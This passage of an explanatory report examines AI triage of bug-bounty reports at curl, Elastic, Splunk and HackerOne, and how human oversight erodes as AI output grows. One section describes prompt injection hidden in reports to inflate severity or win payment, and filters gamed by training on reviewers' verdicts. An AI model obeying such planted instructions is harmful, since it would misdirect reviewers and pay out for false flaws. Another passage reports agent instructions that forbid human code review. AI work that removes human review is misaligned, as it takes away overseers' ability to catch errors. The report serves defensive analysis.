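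A larger team can also spend more hours on each report. Stenberg likes colleagues to comment on reports so that the team reaches the right decision. If one person judged most reports alone, the same team could handle more of them, but nobody else would notice that person's mistakes.

Trust also limits review capacity, but curl now handles less severe reports in public, so its maintainers can judge a stranger's work before giving that person access to anything secret. They still have to read these contributions and make the final decision.

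Paying people who already have the knowledge and the trust may be the quickest way to add capacity. A maintainer who goes from three hours a week to 40 works as many hours as 13 such part-timers and already knows the code. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he wanted more companies to buy support contracts so that curl could pay more developers. He did not expect much to change. curl belongs to no company or foundation, so no organisation can assign it more staff.

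### AI triage by the recipient

Recipients can also use AI to judge reports faster. *Agents vs. agents*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes such a system in unusual detail. It says the company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report.

HackerOne's own AI first removes some reports. An agent running on Claude then summarises each remaining claim and checks whether the behaviour is intended. It also assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has equivalent access. For example, an attack that only an administrator can carry out may achieve nothing the administrator could not already do. The agent also scores the severity and recommends what to do.

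A second agent makes its own assessment before it sees the first agent's. If the two fundamentally disagree, the system stops and gives the report to an engineer. The agents recommend rejecting roughly 70% of reports at this stage. The system tests suitable reports from the remainder by installing Elastic's products on a separate temporary machine and following the reporter's steps. About half of these attempts confirm the finding. Many others fail because the reporter tested an old version or the software is behaving as intended.

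The system costs about $2 per report, and a person makes the final decision. In a test on 764 old reports, it reached the same conclusion as Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. But Elastic had adjusted the rules using its whole archive of more than 3,300 reports, which probably included those 764, so the system may do worse on new ones. Elastic considers the system's performance on new reports the number that matters, but had not yet published it.

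An agreement rate also doesn't show which mistakes the system makes. If engineers had rejected 80% of the old reports, a program that rejected everything would agree with them 80% of the time. Repeated adjustments raised the system's precision from 52% to 68% on a sample of 300 reports. At 68%, engineers had rejected about a third of the reports the system would have accepted. Elastic does not say how many valid reports the system rejected, the figure that matters most for users' safety.

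Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a similar tool at the software company Splunk. Triage by hand took two to three hours per report, and the tool proposed a verdict up to 20 times faster, not counting the time a person then spends on the evidence. The tool needs positive proof before it labels a report a duplicate or a false alarm. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, it posts no verdict.

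Nitu gives no accuracy figure and asks what "99% confidence" would mean. It could be the rate of agreement with a human reviewer, the share of correct answers on a test, or just a score the model gives its own work.

HackerOne also offers its customers AI triage, in which several agents check whether a report meets the programme's rules, look for duplicates and suggest a priority. Pearson and Russchen report in *56% Faster Validation* that early users took 56% less time to validate findings.

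HackerOne's software looks for duplicates by comparing the type of weakness, the input used in the attack and other details with earlier reports. Pearson and Russchen, in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, report that the software cut the median time for recognising duplicates from 94 seconds to 62. Between 80% and 95% of its recommendations were right. Saving half a minute per report, or about nine hours per 1,000 reports, is useful but small compared with the hours needed to judge an accurate report.

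A recipient can search its own private reports, which senders cannot see, but that search will not find every duplicate. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that developers fix many vulnerabilities without any public report. If a language model presents one of those fixes as a new discovery, there may be no earlier report to match.

### How well models judge reports

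Independent tests give less encouraging results than the companies' own tests. *From Reviewers' Lens* used 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which 86% were valid. GPT-5 classified 82% of its test reports correctly, so labelling every report valid would have been more accurate. The model accepted 91% of the valid reports but recognised only 28% of the invalid ones.

GPT-5 did much better when the researchers gave it similar past reports and the reasons reviewers had rejected them. For reports about leaked information, the share of invalid reports it recognised rose from 29% to 86%, and it accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Adding a list of the products each bounty covered did not help.

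If these rates applied to 100 reports of which 15 were valid, a mix closer to curl's, GPT-5 alone would pass about 14 valid reports and 62 invalid ones, so reviewers would still have to read three-quarters of the total. With the past decisions, it would pass about 13 valid and 12 invalid. The second filter would save reviewers a lot of time but lose one or two of every 15 valid reports.

A model trained on past decisions can also reproduce the reviewers' prejudices. The researchers compared 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. Some of those reporters may have explained their findings better. But in one case, two reports described the same weakness in different websites with nearly the same demonstration, and only the one from the well-known reporter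 succeeded.

Models are especially poor at judging severity. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports whose severity the software's maker and the researcher had agreed on. The best result without extra training was 49.6% correct, while always answering "medium" would have been 39.2% correct. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

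Most of the errors were overestimates. Feng and colleagues explain that a high rating needs only one plausible attack, while a low rating needs evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports seldom contain. One report showed that a user could change an email address without entering a password. A more advanced model scored the flaw 6.1 on the assumption that an attacker could use it to take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. After the researchers separated what the reporter had observed from what they had claimed, the same model scored it 4.2.

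Most of the eight models are old, and newer ones may be more accurate. But projects that want to keep unfixed flaws secret may have to run small models on their own computers, and the small models were generally less accurate without extra training. Curl no longer has this problem with its less severe reports, since they are public.

### When sender and recipient use similar models

If the recipient checks reports with the same model and the same information as the sender, the model will probably accept most of what it accepted for the sender, so its approval adds little evidence that a report is valid.

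Using a different model helps only partly, because capable models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes overlap substantially more between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. If every pair had that correlation, averaging all ten would reduce random error only about as much as averaging three or four independent judges. Errors overlapped even more among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

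Requiring every model to agree can also discard the best findings. When Contrast Security ran three scanners on a 50,000-line program, the scanners produced 59 different findings, only three of which appeared in all three lists. The two clearest real vulnerabilities appeared in only two of the lists.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) suggests a way to expose some shared mistakes. It pairs each claim with its opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In triage, a reviewer could ask a model separately whether an attacker can reach a function and whether an attacker cannot. This would reveal contradictory answers, but it would not catch two models that consistently hold the same false belief.

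A recipient gains more by giving its model what the sender lacked, such as private reports, past decisions, knowledge of how the product is meant to work and a clean test system. Elastic found that telling the agent how often the company had accepted each type of report improved accuracy more than any other change.

### Reports written to pass the filter

A sender can also try to manipulate the recipient's AI, most simply by hiding instructions in the report to raise the severity or approve a payment. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system, because anyone can send a report. Its agent therefore cannot post messages publicly or use the company's HackerOne account. A sender could also include malicious code, so reproducers run on machines that shut down after 30 minutes.

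A report can influence a model even if it contains no hidden instructions. In early versions of Elastic's system, more than 30% of analyses adopted the reporter's language without checking it. A sender who describes every flaw as critical could benefit from this even with no intent to deceive.

Senders who submit many reports can learn what a filter accepts. Some of the accounts Bugcrowd banned seemed to be training AI systems on its reviewers' verdicts. The same method would work against an AI filter and could produce reports that pass whether or not they describe real flaws.

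A system that learns from each decision is easier to influence in this way. HackerOne's software uses reviewers' decisions to improve its later recommendations. Elastic's does not yet, partly to prevent senders from gradually shifting its standards, though the company plans to add this. Splunk's tool learns only from lessons that people have reviewed, which is slower but gives them a chance to notice a harmful change.

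### Approving verdicts without checking them

All three companies keep people involved, but a person who approves an AI verdict may not have examined it. After five months, HackerOne's customers were accepting 94% of its AI's recommendations. The recommendations may have been very good, or busy reviewers may have approved them by habit. Even if 6% of the recommendations were wrong, they might not have been the 6% that customers rejected.

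Elastic says that because a person reviews every report, the agent's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety". This is true only if the person would notice when the agent wrongly rejects a real vulnerability. An engineer who has read many correct explanations for rejecting reports has little reason to look further when the next one is similar and sounds confident.

Nitu tries to prevent this by limiting each session to three reports and showing gaps in the evidence beside the verdict. But if engineers examined every report as thoroughly as before, the AI would save them very little time.

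A random audit is a compromise between checking every report an AI rejects and checking none. Suppose an AI rejects 1,000 reports, of which 20 describe real vulnerabilities. If engineers spend 45 minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen rejections, they will need 75 hours and find two of the vulnerabilities on average. This would show them roughly how often the AI wrongly rejects a report, but they would miss the other 18 vulnerabilities. Checking all 1,000 rejections would take 750 hours.

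### What this means for human oversight of AI

Software companies have a similar problem with code written by AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the factory-management principle that speeding up one step does not raise total output if a later step is the bottleneck. It cites data from the analytics company Faros AI showing that teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks, while the time needed to review a change rose by 91%.

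When review cannot keep up, people may do less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. The company kept pace by letting some work skip human review, and substantive human reviews never returned to their earlier speed. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so some of the skipped reviews may have been unnecessary, though developers reverse only the mistakes they notice.

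*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of the same trend in open-source AI projects. AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to receive a human review. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code than before, even on changes that showed no sign of AI use. The reviewers may have paid less attention, or automated tools may have caught problems they would once have mentioned.

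*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the resulting disagreement over human review. Some developers want to remove it because it delays everything else, and one company's instructions to its agents forbid people to review code. Others think people must stay involved at every step because they are responsible for the result. The curl project takes the second position. AI tools comment on proposed changes to its code, but human reviewers still read the changes.

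Vulnerability reports are easier to oversee than much other AI work because reviewers can settle many of the claims by running the code. Many research plans and policy recommendations cannot be tested so quickly. Researchers can also object when their reports are wrongly rejected, whereas an AI system's mistake in other work may go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to complain.

Even with testing, people still have to judge how important each finding is. In the batch curl received from OSS Scanner, perfect testing could have removed at most the four findings that described no real problem. The maintainers would still have had to decide which of the other 41 could harm anyone.
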